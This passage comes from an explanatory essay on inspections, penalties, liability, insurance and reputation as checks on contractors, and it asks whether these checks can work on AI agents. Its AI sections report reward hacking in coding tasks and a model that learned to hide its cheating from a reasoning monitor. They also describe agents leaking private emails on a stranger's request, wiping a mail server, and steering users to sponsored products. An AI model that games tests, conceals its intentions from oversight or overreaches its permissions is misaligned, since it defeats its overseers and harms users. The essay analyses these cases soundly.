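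An inspection with a 10% chance of detection can prevent most cheating if it deters builders, but removes only 10% of the defects if it doesn't. Deterrence works only on defects that the builder chooses to risk, not on honest mistakes.

### Which evidence should affect pay

Becker's condition is easiest to apply when an inspection clearly shows who cheated, and harder when a billing run crashes, which may be bad luck. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out when further evidence should change what the contractor earns.

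In Holmstrom's model, the client sees a result that depends on both the contractor's effort and luck. If pay depends entirely on the result, the contractor has a strong incentive to work hard but also bears all the risk of bad luck, and so will charge more. A fixed fee removes both the risk and the incentive. The best contract is a compromise in which bonuses and penalties are larger when the result is stronger evidence that the contractor did or did not make the expected effort.

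Now suppose the client can also see a signal, y, such as a test log. Holmstrom proved that a contract using the signal can make both sides better off if, and only if, the signal contains information about effort that the result doesn't. The signal is worthless when the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

f(x, y; a) = k(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in h, which doesn't contain y. Once the client knows the result, the signal therefore reveals nothing more about effort.

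One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also stop because of a part that the repairman doesn't maintain. If the client can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failed part wasn't one he maintains. In the billing case, a log proving that the contractor ran the tests should likewise reduce the penalty for the crash.

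Even a noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. If collecting it is expensive, the client can limit investigations to jobs with bad results or to a random sample. Holmstrom adds that very rare investigations are enough if they reveal exactly what the contractor did and the contract can impose heavy penalties. This agrees with Becker, but few inspections are that precise.

Holmstrom's proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also allows for larger changes, such as not doing the work at all.

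### What happens to the work nobody measures

Paying for good results on one part of a job can make the other parts worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use this effect to explain why few home-remodeling contracts reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner. Homeowners also want courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can better specify and check its quality.

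In their model, the contractor divides attention between quality, which nobody can measure, and speed, which the client can. An hour spent on either is equally burdensome, so the contractor works on whichever pays more. If the client pays a bonus for speed and nothing for quality, the contractor spends no time on quality. When a job without quality is worthless, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for speed.

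Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument assumes that contractors will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and, if no task earns a bonus, will divide their time as the client asks. A fixed fee would get no work from a contractor who works only for rewards. They note that the clauses may also be missing because homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel the deadline.

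In the warehouse contract, liquidated damages have the same effect as a bonus for speed. If compacting the ground properly takes ten days and the builder is already late, skipping it avoids $10,000 in damages. This raises the gain from cheating on the foundations from $50,000 to $60,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it rises from $500,000 to $600,000. So a company that insists on a deadline needs to inspect the ground before the pour.

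Another solution is to divide the work according to how easily the client can measure it. The company could pay one contractor by results for moving the records and pay another a fixed fee for resolving doubtful merges. Owning the business can also discourage people from neglecting work that isn't measured. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of restaurants the chain owns typically receive no explicit bonus. Unlike a manager, a franchisee who neglected the restaurant to increase this month's sales would damage their own business.

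### Contractors with little to lose

The builder in the example needs to face a loss of more than $500,000. Suppose everything the builder could lose, including the firm itself, is worth $100,000. A court can award five times that, but the builder will still lose only $100,000. To make cheating on the foundations unprofitable, p has to be at least $50,000 ÷ $100,000, so the company has to catch the builder at least half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

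Lawyers call people and firms judgment-proof if they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such parties take too little care and accept risky work that they would turn down if they had to pay for all its consequences. An AI agent is an extreme case because it owns nothing.

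How much a designer's limited assets matter depends on the legal rule. Suppose a design error would cause $1 million of damage, and a $4,000 check reduces its probability from 2% to 1%. The check prevents $10,000 of damage on average, so the designer ought to make it. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, a designer with only $300,000 in assets reduces their own expected loss by 1% of $300,000, or $3,000, so they skip the check.

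Under a negligence rule, a designer who has taken proper care owes nothing. The check therefore removes the designer's entire 2% risk of losing $300,000. This saves an expected $6,000, so the designer makes the check. Shavell proved that this effect leads people to take care at lower levels of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. A designer with only $100,000 would still skip the check under either rule, because it would save only $2,000.

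Insurance ensures there is money for the victim, but it can make the contractor more or less careful. An insurer that can see how carefully a builder works will charge careless builders more, which restores the incentive to take care. One that can't see this charges everyone the same, and in Shavell's model a fully insured builder then takes no care, while an uninsured one would still worry about losing the $100,000. Holmstrom's analysis suggests a partial remedy: a deductible, which leaves the first part of every loss to the policyholder.

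Poor firms are also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured against a $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they could never have covered. Clients and governments therefore often make insurance compulsory, or deal only with firms that have a minimum level of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that such requirements can undesirably shut out some firms. A small firm may do careful work and be able to pay for the harm it causes on average, even if it couldn't afford the worst case.

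The client can also make a party with more money liable. A large construction group may sign the contract through a subsidiary with few assets, in which case the client should ask the parent company for a guarantee. Shavell expects adding a liable party to reduce risk if that party has assets at stake and can control how the work is done. The threat of prison can deter people with no money, but imprisonment is expensive for society, and a client can't write it into a contract.

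### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested deterrence on 608 village road projects in Java. A national program gave each village about $8,800 for infrastructure, mostly to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired workers and built the road.

The program already used milestone payments. It released 40% of the money at the start, another 40% later and the final 20% near the end. The team had to get its accounts approved at an open village meeting before collecting the second and third installments. Each project also had a 4% chance of a government audit.

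After the villages received their budgets but before construction began, Olken arranged for 283 randomly chosen villages to be told that they would certainly be audited. The other 325 kept the usual 4% chance of an audit. Because neighboring villages share news, all the study villages in a subdistrict received the same treatment. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, where officials might have to answer to their neighbors for missing money.

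To measure theft, Olken sent separate teams of engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten square holes, each 40 centimeters wide, at random locations in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported.

Some sand blows off trucks even without theft, so Olken built four short test roads, measured the materials before and after, and allowed for the usual losses. Both groups' figures in the table depend on this correction, so the difference between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

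| Spending missing from | Villages with a 4% chance of audit | Villages certain of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Roads and smaller structures | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Road materials | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Unskilled labor on roads | 31.2% | 23.1% |

Missing spending on roads fell by 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, and one way of analyzing the roads alone put the drop at 4.8 points. But when Olken included culverts and other smaller structures, the drop was about nine points under every method.

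The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the drop in missing spending. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and others only after. Missing spending fell by about the same amount in both groups, even though the engineers took their samples in the second group before any auditor had arrived.

Some officials seem to have found another way to profit, by hiring relatives. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in villages that expected an audit than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These increases are large, since only 30% of households had such work. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. Officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, so Olken treats the evidence of nepotism as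 suggestive.

Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly faulty procedures, such as incomplete ledgers or missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that a cheat is penalized, which can stay low even if auditors visit every project. The size of the penalty, F, also matters. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

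Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where the team presented its accounts. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Less of the money for wages went missing, probably because workers at the meetings could demand their own pay, while nobody had as strong a reason to question spending on gravel. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that greater participation substantially reduced missing spending only in villages where an audit was not certain. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they expect auditors to do it. A client who adds a second form of oversight may therefore gain less than expected.

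An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but the experiment tested only audit rates of 4% and 100%.

### Disputes, defensive work and insolvency

A penalty deters only if the client can collect it. If the client would have to spend $60,000 on lawyers to recover $50,000 from the builder, it probably won't sue, and a builder who knows this can ignore the threat. Retainage helps because the client already holds the money, so the builder is the one who has to sue. But it also creates a temptation for the client. A client that is short of cash can exaggerate a few defects and refuse to release the $50,000, and a small builder may accept $30,000 to avoid a lawsuit.

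Many building contracts therefore have an architect or engineer decide when each payment is due. The client usually chooses and pays this person, so builders may doubt their impartiality, much as the regulator in Gujarat had reason to doubt auditors hired by the polluting plants. Good records made during the work make such disputes easier to settle. For example, photographs taken before the foundations are poured can clear an honest builder as well as expose a dishonest one.

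Contractors who fear liability may also do work mainly to protect themselves. They commission extra reports, ask the client to sign off on trivial decisions, and fill their advice with so many warnings that it's hard to act on. The client pays for this through a higher price.

More seriously, a badly designed penalty can lead an honest contractor to hide a mistake. Suppose the builder discovers after the pour that one section of the foundations is too shallow. Repairing it would cost $50,000, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of losing $600,000, an average loss of $60,000. A builder who weighs only the money will report the fault. But if the contract also imposes a $20,000 penalty for every defect, even one the builder reports, reporting costs $70,000 and hiding the fault becomes cheaper. Clients should therefore charge contractors much less for mistakes they report than for mistakes the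 client discovers.

Finally, the contractor may go out of business before the defects appear. The British construction company Carillion went into liquidation in January 2018 while it was building a new hospital in Liverpool. Engineers learned the extent of the building's structural faults only after that, when the company that should have repaired them no longer could. The faults required major strengthening work, and the hospital opened in October 2022, more than five years late.

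## Whether penalties and liability can work on AI agents

Carillion had money to lose until it collapsed, but an AI agent never has any. This is the basis of an argument that AI agents need stricter checks than people do. It has four steps:

1. Liability improves work by making the worker expect a loss.
2. An AI agent owns nothing, and nobody can sue it, imprison it or dismiss it in a way it has to fear.
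3. Liability therefore can't discipline the agent.
4. Checks that are adequate for people, because people fear getting caught, are therefore inadequate for AI agents.

### Why the usual pressures have nothing to act on

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, start from American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and lawyers. These people owe their clients fiduciary duties: they must put the client's interests first, disclose what the client would want to know, work with care and follow lawful instructions. Agency law penalizes disloyalty rather than assuming that brokers are loyal by nature. Brokers comply in large part because they want to protect their income, reputation and freedom, concerns that an AI agent doesn't have.

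This affects ordinary judgment as well as honesty. A contractor who isn't sure whether two records belong to the same customer has a selfish reason to stop and ask, because a wrong guess could cost money. According to Cheong and colleagues, somebody has to give an AI agent that caution beforehand, through training or instructions. The manager would have to foresee the problem of the two Maria Lopezes to warn the agent about it.

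The alternative is to make a company pay, which Cheong and colleagues think existing law does badly. One company may train the model, another run it on its servers and a third build the agent around it, while the user writes the instructions. If the agent merges the wrong customer records, any of these parties may have contributed to the error. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer tested too little or knew about the risk and accepted it.

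Employers are usually liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, under a rule called respondeat superior. Courts decide what counts as part of the job by asking questions that make little sense for an AI agent, such as whether the employee acted for personal reasons. Cheong and colleagues still want companies to pay, and suggest liability without proof of fault for certain kinds of harm, easier rules of evidence and better records of what agents do.

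### Making the companies behind the agent pay

Even when people do the work, the penalty often falls on their employer. If the ground under the warehouse was badly compacted, the building firm loses the retainage, not the laborer who compacted it. The firm responds by supervising its workers, training them and replacing those who do badly. A company that uses AI agents can do most of this too. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, block dangerous commands, add checks or switch to another model.

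Courts can already hold such companies liable in simple cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which is far easier to judge than six weeks of database work.

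Liability could even work better on a developer than on individual contractors, because one improvement changes every copy of the agent. Suppose an agent does 10,000 migrations a year and ruins 2% of them, and each failure costs the client $60,000 on average. A $2 million improvement that halved the failure rate would prevent 100 failures and $6 million in losses, so a developer that paid for every failure would make it. If clients recover their losses in only one case in ten, the improvement saves the developer just $600,000, and the developer has no financial reason to make it. Clients would have to recover their losses in at least a third of cases for the improvement to cover its cost.

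To hold a company liable under a negligence rule, a client has to prove that the company took too little care. Cheong and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what careful work by an AI agent looks like. Benchmarks rank models, but a court can't use them to determine what standard an agent should have met.

The manager could get one kind of evidence that isn't available against a contractor by having the same agent repeat the merging step 100 times on the saved copy of the data. If 20 runs merge the wrong customers, the original failure was not a fluke. This wouldn't prove negligence. The developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model by then, so the contract should require the developer to keep it available.

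The company that pays for a failure also has to be able to find its cause. Only the developer can retrain the model, but it usually can't see the client's data. The firm that set up the agent can see the data and chose the agent's permissions. If the developer gets a $60,000 bill without the log, it learns only that something went wrong. If the developer always pays the full loss, the firm that let the agent delete the original records has little reason to be more careful next time. A contract should therefore give both companies access to the log after a failure and divide the loss according to what each could have prevented.

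### Training as a substitute for punishment

A developer that loses money over bad work will probably change how it trains the agent. Developers already score attempts lower when they detect cheating, and training then makes similar attempts rarer. This resembles deterrence, and the arithmetic is similar.

Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, and honest work succeeds 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Cheating always looks successful unless the grader detects it, in which case it scores −F. If the grader detects a cheat with probability p, training favors honest work when

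(1 − p) − p × F < 0.6

With the penalty F at 1, a crude cheat that the grader catches 90% of the time scores −0.8 on average, so training suppresses it, but a subtle cheat caught 10% of the time averages 0.8, so training encourages it. The developer would need a penalty above 3 to make the subtle cheat score worse than honest work.

In training, an agent's lack of assets doesn't limit the penalty. The penalty F is a number in a program, and the developer can raise it to 300. But no penalty discourages a cheat that the grader never detects, and a very large one can also discourage honest work. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, a penalty of 300 takes an average of six points from each honest attempt, ten times what the attempt earns, so the agent would score better by doing nothing.

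In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, a penalty taught a model to hide its cheating. The model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program stop before the tests could fail, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. A second model read this reasoning and caught most of the cheating. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed such plans, the model eventually stopped mentioning them but still cheated often. Developers are therefore safer if they keep some detection methods out of training and use them only to measure how often the model cheats.

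The lesson about penalties for honest contractors also applies to AI agents. If training scores an agent that admits it couldn't match the balances as badly as one caught inventing them, the agent has no reason to admit failure. Training should score a truthful report of failure clearly higher than a false report of success.

The agent's training also ends before the manager's job begins. A builder can respond to the penalty clause in a particular contract by digging deeper, but the manager can't retrain the agent for one migration. Announcing a test made Claude Fable 5.2 behave better, but the manager can't know whether that would work on a long job.

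### Whether an agent has any reason to cheat

A contractor who skips the comparison of balances saves $4,000 worth of time. An agent has no use for the time or the money, so it lacks this reason to skip the work. Someone could therefore accept that liability can't discipline an agent and still deny that the agent needs stricter checks.

Cheong and colleagues describe failures that look like disloyalty even though the agent had nothing to gain. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent disclosed 124 emails, some with Social Security numbers and bank details, because a stranger said the request was urgent. A clerk who disclosed them might have wanted a bribe. Another agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email. Agents can confuse a stranger's instructions with the owner's because they process all text in the same way and training rewards them for following instructions.

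The company behind the agent may also have its own interests. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions led them to. ZwillGen, a US law firm, notes that product liability doesn't easily deal with this, because a product can be safe and work as designed and still not serve its user. Stanford HAI, a research institute, proposes classifying the developers and deployers of agents as fiduciaries, which would place the duty of loyalty on companies that have something to lose.

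The more often AI agents take shortcuts when nothing deters them, the stricter the checks need to be. In the earlier example of 100 builders, a large penalty left ten cheating, and an inspection that caught 10% of them left nine bad foundations. Suppose AI agents did 100 comparable jobs with no deterrence and took a dangerous shortcut in five. The same inspection would leave four or five bad results, fewer than with the deterred builders. If the agents took shortcuts in 30 jobs, it would leave 27 bad results, and inspectors would have to catch 70% of the shortcuts to get down to nine.

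So only some agents need stricter checks. Published cheating rates vary widely with the model and the task, and none comes from a six-week billing migration. A manager could estimate an agent's rate by giving it several short trial jobs, each with a tempting shortcut, although an agent that recognizes a trial may behave better than usual.

### Giving agents something to lose

Another reply is to change the law so that an AI system can own property. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2021) credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that this may already be possible, because anyone can confer legal personhood on a program by putting it in control of a limited liability company, a common American business form. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) urged Delaware, where many American companies are registered, to give autonomous systems a legal identity so that victims would have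 a defined party to claim damages from.

The most detailed plan is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues first proposed in *How to Count AIs*. As they describe it in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key, and the agent that held the key would control the company's money and computing power. An agent needs these resources whatever its goal, so the threat of losing them should influence it. It would also have a reason to delegate carefully, because a reckless copy of itself could make the company lose its assets.

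An AI agent has been compared to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law holds the employee liable as the person best placed to prevent the harm, and doesn't necessarily make the shareholders pay. The comparison leaves out Walmart itself, which is usually the defendant worth suing.

Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, sets three conditions for money to restrain an agent: the agent must have a lasting identity, place a high value on money and be subject to a legal system that can credibly threaten its assets. An A-corp could meet the first and third conditions even if each agent inside it existed for only a few days. Whether those agents would value the company's money is much less certain. A fine for a bad migration would come after the migration was over, so it would deter only an agent that cared about later jobs.

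Developers could train agents to care about keeping money, so that penalties could deter them from cheating. But such an agent would also have the contractor's motive for skipping the comparison of balances, because less computing would leave the company with more cash.

Owners could also use A-corps to avoid paying, much as a construction group can sign contracts through a subsidiary with few assets. If a company puts $10,000 into an A-corp whose agent then causes $200,000 of damage, the victims may recover only $10,000. A-corps would therefore need minimum assets or compulsory insurance.

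Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May 2026 for "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. These companies would pay for any harm they cause out of their own assets. Arbel and colleagues like this rule but criticize the bill for leaving out the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners, without which a victim might not find out whose agent did the damage. A registry would help victims identify whom to sue even if fines don't deter agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that legal personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they do so under a registered name.

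### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its preamble, reprinted by Lexaris, mentions AI systems. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Manufacturers are liable under the directive even if they took all reasonable care. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company developed it. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. A company's liability isn't reduced when an outsider contributes to the harm, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a document that a defective agent reads.

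Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in two ways that suit AI agents:

- A victim with a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's log. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
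- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

These rules address much of the complaint that nobody can trace an agent's mistake to its source, and Cheong and colleagues cite them as a model. However, companies can still escape liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers can't fully predict how their models will behave, so courts will probably hear this defense often.

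The directive is almost useless for the billing migration. Companies can't claim under it, and the company's billing records are business data, which it doesn't cover. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for the loss of data that isn't used for work, such as family photos an agent deleted. A customer who is billed twice has lost only money, so they can't claim.

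A directive also needs a national law in each member state. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading center-right member argued that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is already a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development. The product directive exempts manufacturers that haven't put a product on the market or into service, so it may not apply when an unreleased model breaks into someone's network during a test. Recent incidents with agents have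 made harm during testing part of the debate, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### Proposals in the United States

The Trump administration argues that lawsuits under existing law will keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes lawyers' doubts about this, as reported by Bloomberg. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with no one liable.

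The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this liability regime ambitious but notes that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

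The draft focuses on third parties, so it would probably do more for a company hacked by somebody else's agent than for a client whose own agent ruined a migration. As of early December, it is not law, and neither are two other proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Victims would not have to argue about what reasonable care means for an AI agent under Trahan's rule, while the senators' bill would leave that to the courts.

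Developers might still use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses, and would ban liability waivers. A second model bill from the institute would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm.

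### Contracts and insurance

Neither the European directive nor the American drafts clearly cover a business that loses money through its own agent, so the contract with the AI company matters most to the manager. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 capped each company's liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over the models' output, but that promise doesn't cover losses from wrong merges.

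If the company has paid the developer $3,000, it can recover at most about $3,000 of a $60,000 loss. The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent failures. The $2 million improvement in the earlier example would prevent 100 failures, but with liability capped at $3,000 per failure, it would save the developer at most $300,000. The developer might still make the improvement to keep its customers.

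Other businesses are also refusing to cover such losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October that they will have to bear any losses that result from giving an agent their login details.

The manager might do better to buy a finished migration from a firm that uses AI agents than to buy access to an agent. Such a firm can agree to a fixed price, retainage and a year's warranty, as a human contractor would. It chooses the model, sets the permissions and can read the log, so it is in a good position to prevent failures. It also needs enough assets or insurance to pay for the failures it doesn't prevent, since its claim against the developer may be capped at a few thousand dollars.

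Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Verisk drafts standard policies for American insurers, and since January 2026 it has offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

Some insurers offer specialist policies for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began to sell a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. If the policy defines expected performance as the tool's performance at the start, an agent that has always ruined 2% of its jobs may never trigger a payment. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against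 a standard it helped create and arranges insurance for them.

An insurer can learn more about an agent than about a builder, because it can run the same agent on hundreds of test jobs. It can then charge according to the failure rate, which gives the buyer a reason to choose a reliable agent. But identical agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 migrations, each with a 1% chance of a $60,000 loss. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims, or $6 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the migrations use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update ruins them all, the average is still 100 claims, but the insurer could face 10,000 at once, or $600 million. This gives insurers a reason to set low limits or exclude AI altogether.

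Ordinary liability insurance generally doesn't pay to rebuild a company's own records, so before accepting a policy, the manager should ask whether it covers that as well as customers' claims. Keeping the saved copy of the old database would make rebuilding cheaper, and would probably cost less than insuring against the loss.

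## Reputation and track record

Before hiring the contractor, the manager probably phoned a few of the contractor's earlier clients. The calls took an hour, much less time than any of the checks described so far, and they may increase the manager's trust more than two days of acceptance testing would.

Good references justify trust in two ways. They help predict the work, because someone who has moved twenty billing systems without trouble will probably manage another. They also give the contractor a reputation to protect, and so a reason to take care even where nobody will look. A contractor may offer only one of these grounds for trust. One who retires next month may have an excellent track record (the documented results of earlier work) but no reason to protect it, while a newcomer with no record may badly want a first good reference.

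### What a good name is worth

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), considered sellers whose promises no court will enforce. Customers can't judge the quality before they buy, but they stop buying from a seller who has cheated them. Such a seller does honest work when

value of future business > one-time gain from cheating

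The value of future business is the profit on later sales beyond what the seller could earn elsewhere, with later years counting for less. Suppose the contractor does one job a year for the company and earns $1,000 more than on other work. At an interest rate of 10%, $1,000 a year from next year onward is worth $1,000 ÷ 0.10 = $10,000 today. Skipping the comparison of balances saves $4,000, which is less than the business is worth, so a contractor who is sure to be found out and lose that business will make the comparison.

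But the manager's two-day check has only a one-in-five chance of revealing the shortcut. The expected loss is then $2,000, so taking the shortcut is profitable. The contractor would have to earn more than $2,000 extra on each yearly job for honesty to be the better choice, unless other clients would also hear about the shortcut and stay away.

A contractor who charges just enough to break even has no future profit to lose, even if they have a good reputation. Klein and Leffler therefore argue that customers have to pay a premium for quality they can't check in advance. A manager who always takes the lowest bid may hire contractors who don't mind losing the next job.

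Buyers pay more when a seller has a good reputation. In an experiment reported in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2025), an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. The same person sold both sets, so the difference reflects the name rather than the seller's skill.

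Wanting a good reputation can lead contractors to improve their work even before anyone uses their record to choose among them. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied an Italian power and water company that in 2007 began scoring its street-lighting and electrical-substation contractors on 136 points of quality and safety. Three months later, the company announced that the scores would count for 25% in future auctions and price for 75%, but it kept awarding contracts on price alone until 2010.

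Contractors met 25% of the requirements before the announcement and more than 80% after the last of five meetings about the new system. Nearly all of them improved, so the gain didn't come only from replacing bad contractors with good ones. They improved most on the points that carried the most weight. Prices fell at first, probably because contractors were competing for jobs that could earn them a score. Once they had good scores, prices rose by up to 9% of the maximum the company was willing to pay, which is consistent with the premium Klein and Leffler describe.

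The highest estimate of the policy's cost to the company is €2.4 million a year. Decarolis and colleagues value the fatal accidents it prevented at €3.5 million or more. But the company scored only these contractors, so nobody knows how others would have changed over the same years. Some of those it scored may also have improved because the audits showed them what they were doing wrong.

### Licenses, signatures and commit rights

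A manager who can't phone a worker's earlier clients can rely on someone else's judgment of the worker, such as a license. A public board examines electricians or engineers before they may practice and can revoke the license later, so a license is evidence of skill and gives its holder something to lose.

Customers don't seem to give licenses much weight. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that demand on an online home improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a license the platform had verified. According to MIT Sloan, the same research found that stricter licensing rules reduced competition and raised prices without making customers more satisfied. But satisfaction is a poor test of work that customers can't see. A homeowner may give five stars to an electrician who left dangerous wiring behind the wall.

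Engineers also stake their licenses on particular pieces of work by signing and sealing the drawings. The California Code of Regulations, under *Responsible Charge*, requires the engineer who signs to be able to answer other qualified engineers' questions about the decisions in the project. The answers must show that the engineer made those decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough to do so.

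The US National Society of Professional Engineers has applied this idea to AI. In its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an engineer uses AI to draft a report and a set of designs. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only skims the designs before sealing them, and the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing designs without being in charge of how they were made. Its definition of being in charge is stricter than California's, because reviewing documents only after someone else has prepared them doesn't count.

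A licensed professional who signs an AI agent's work risks losing their license. The manager could ask for something similar on the migration, even though the law doesn't normally require a licensed engineer for such a job. A database engineer would direct the agent, sign the result and then explain to a colleague why the merging rule treats two customers as one, which the engineer should be able to do before signing.

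Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve, license contributors less formally. Newcomers submit changes for someone else to review and accept. Trusted contributors, called committers, can change the code themselves. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Guide for new project committers*, colleagues usually review committers' changes afterwards.

In a typical Apache project, members of the managing committee watch a contributor for some time and discuss the candidate in private. The candidate needs at least three votes in favor and no veto. The Apache Software Foundation suggests that members consider how the person responds to criticism and whether their changes need only a cursory review. It also advises against waiting too long, since the project keeps every old version of its code and can reverse mistakes.

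### The xz backdoor

This advice suits honest contributors who sometimes make mistakes. In 2024, another open-source project discovered that it had placed the same kind of trust in someone who didn't deserve it.

Most versions of the Linux operating system include xz Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. During 2022, people unknown to the project complained on its mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon began publishing new versions.

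Two versions of xz that Jia Tan published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let whoever held the right key take control of affected computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and disclosed the backdoor publicly on March 29. By then the new versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, so most of the world's servers were safe. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many investigators suspect that the people who pressed Collin belonged to the same operation.

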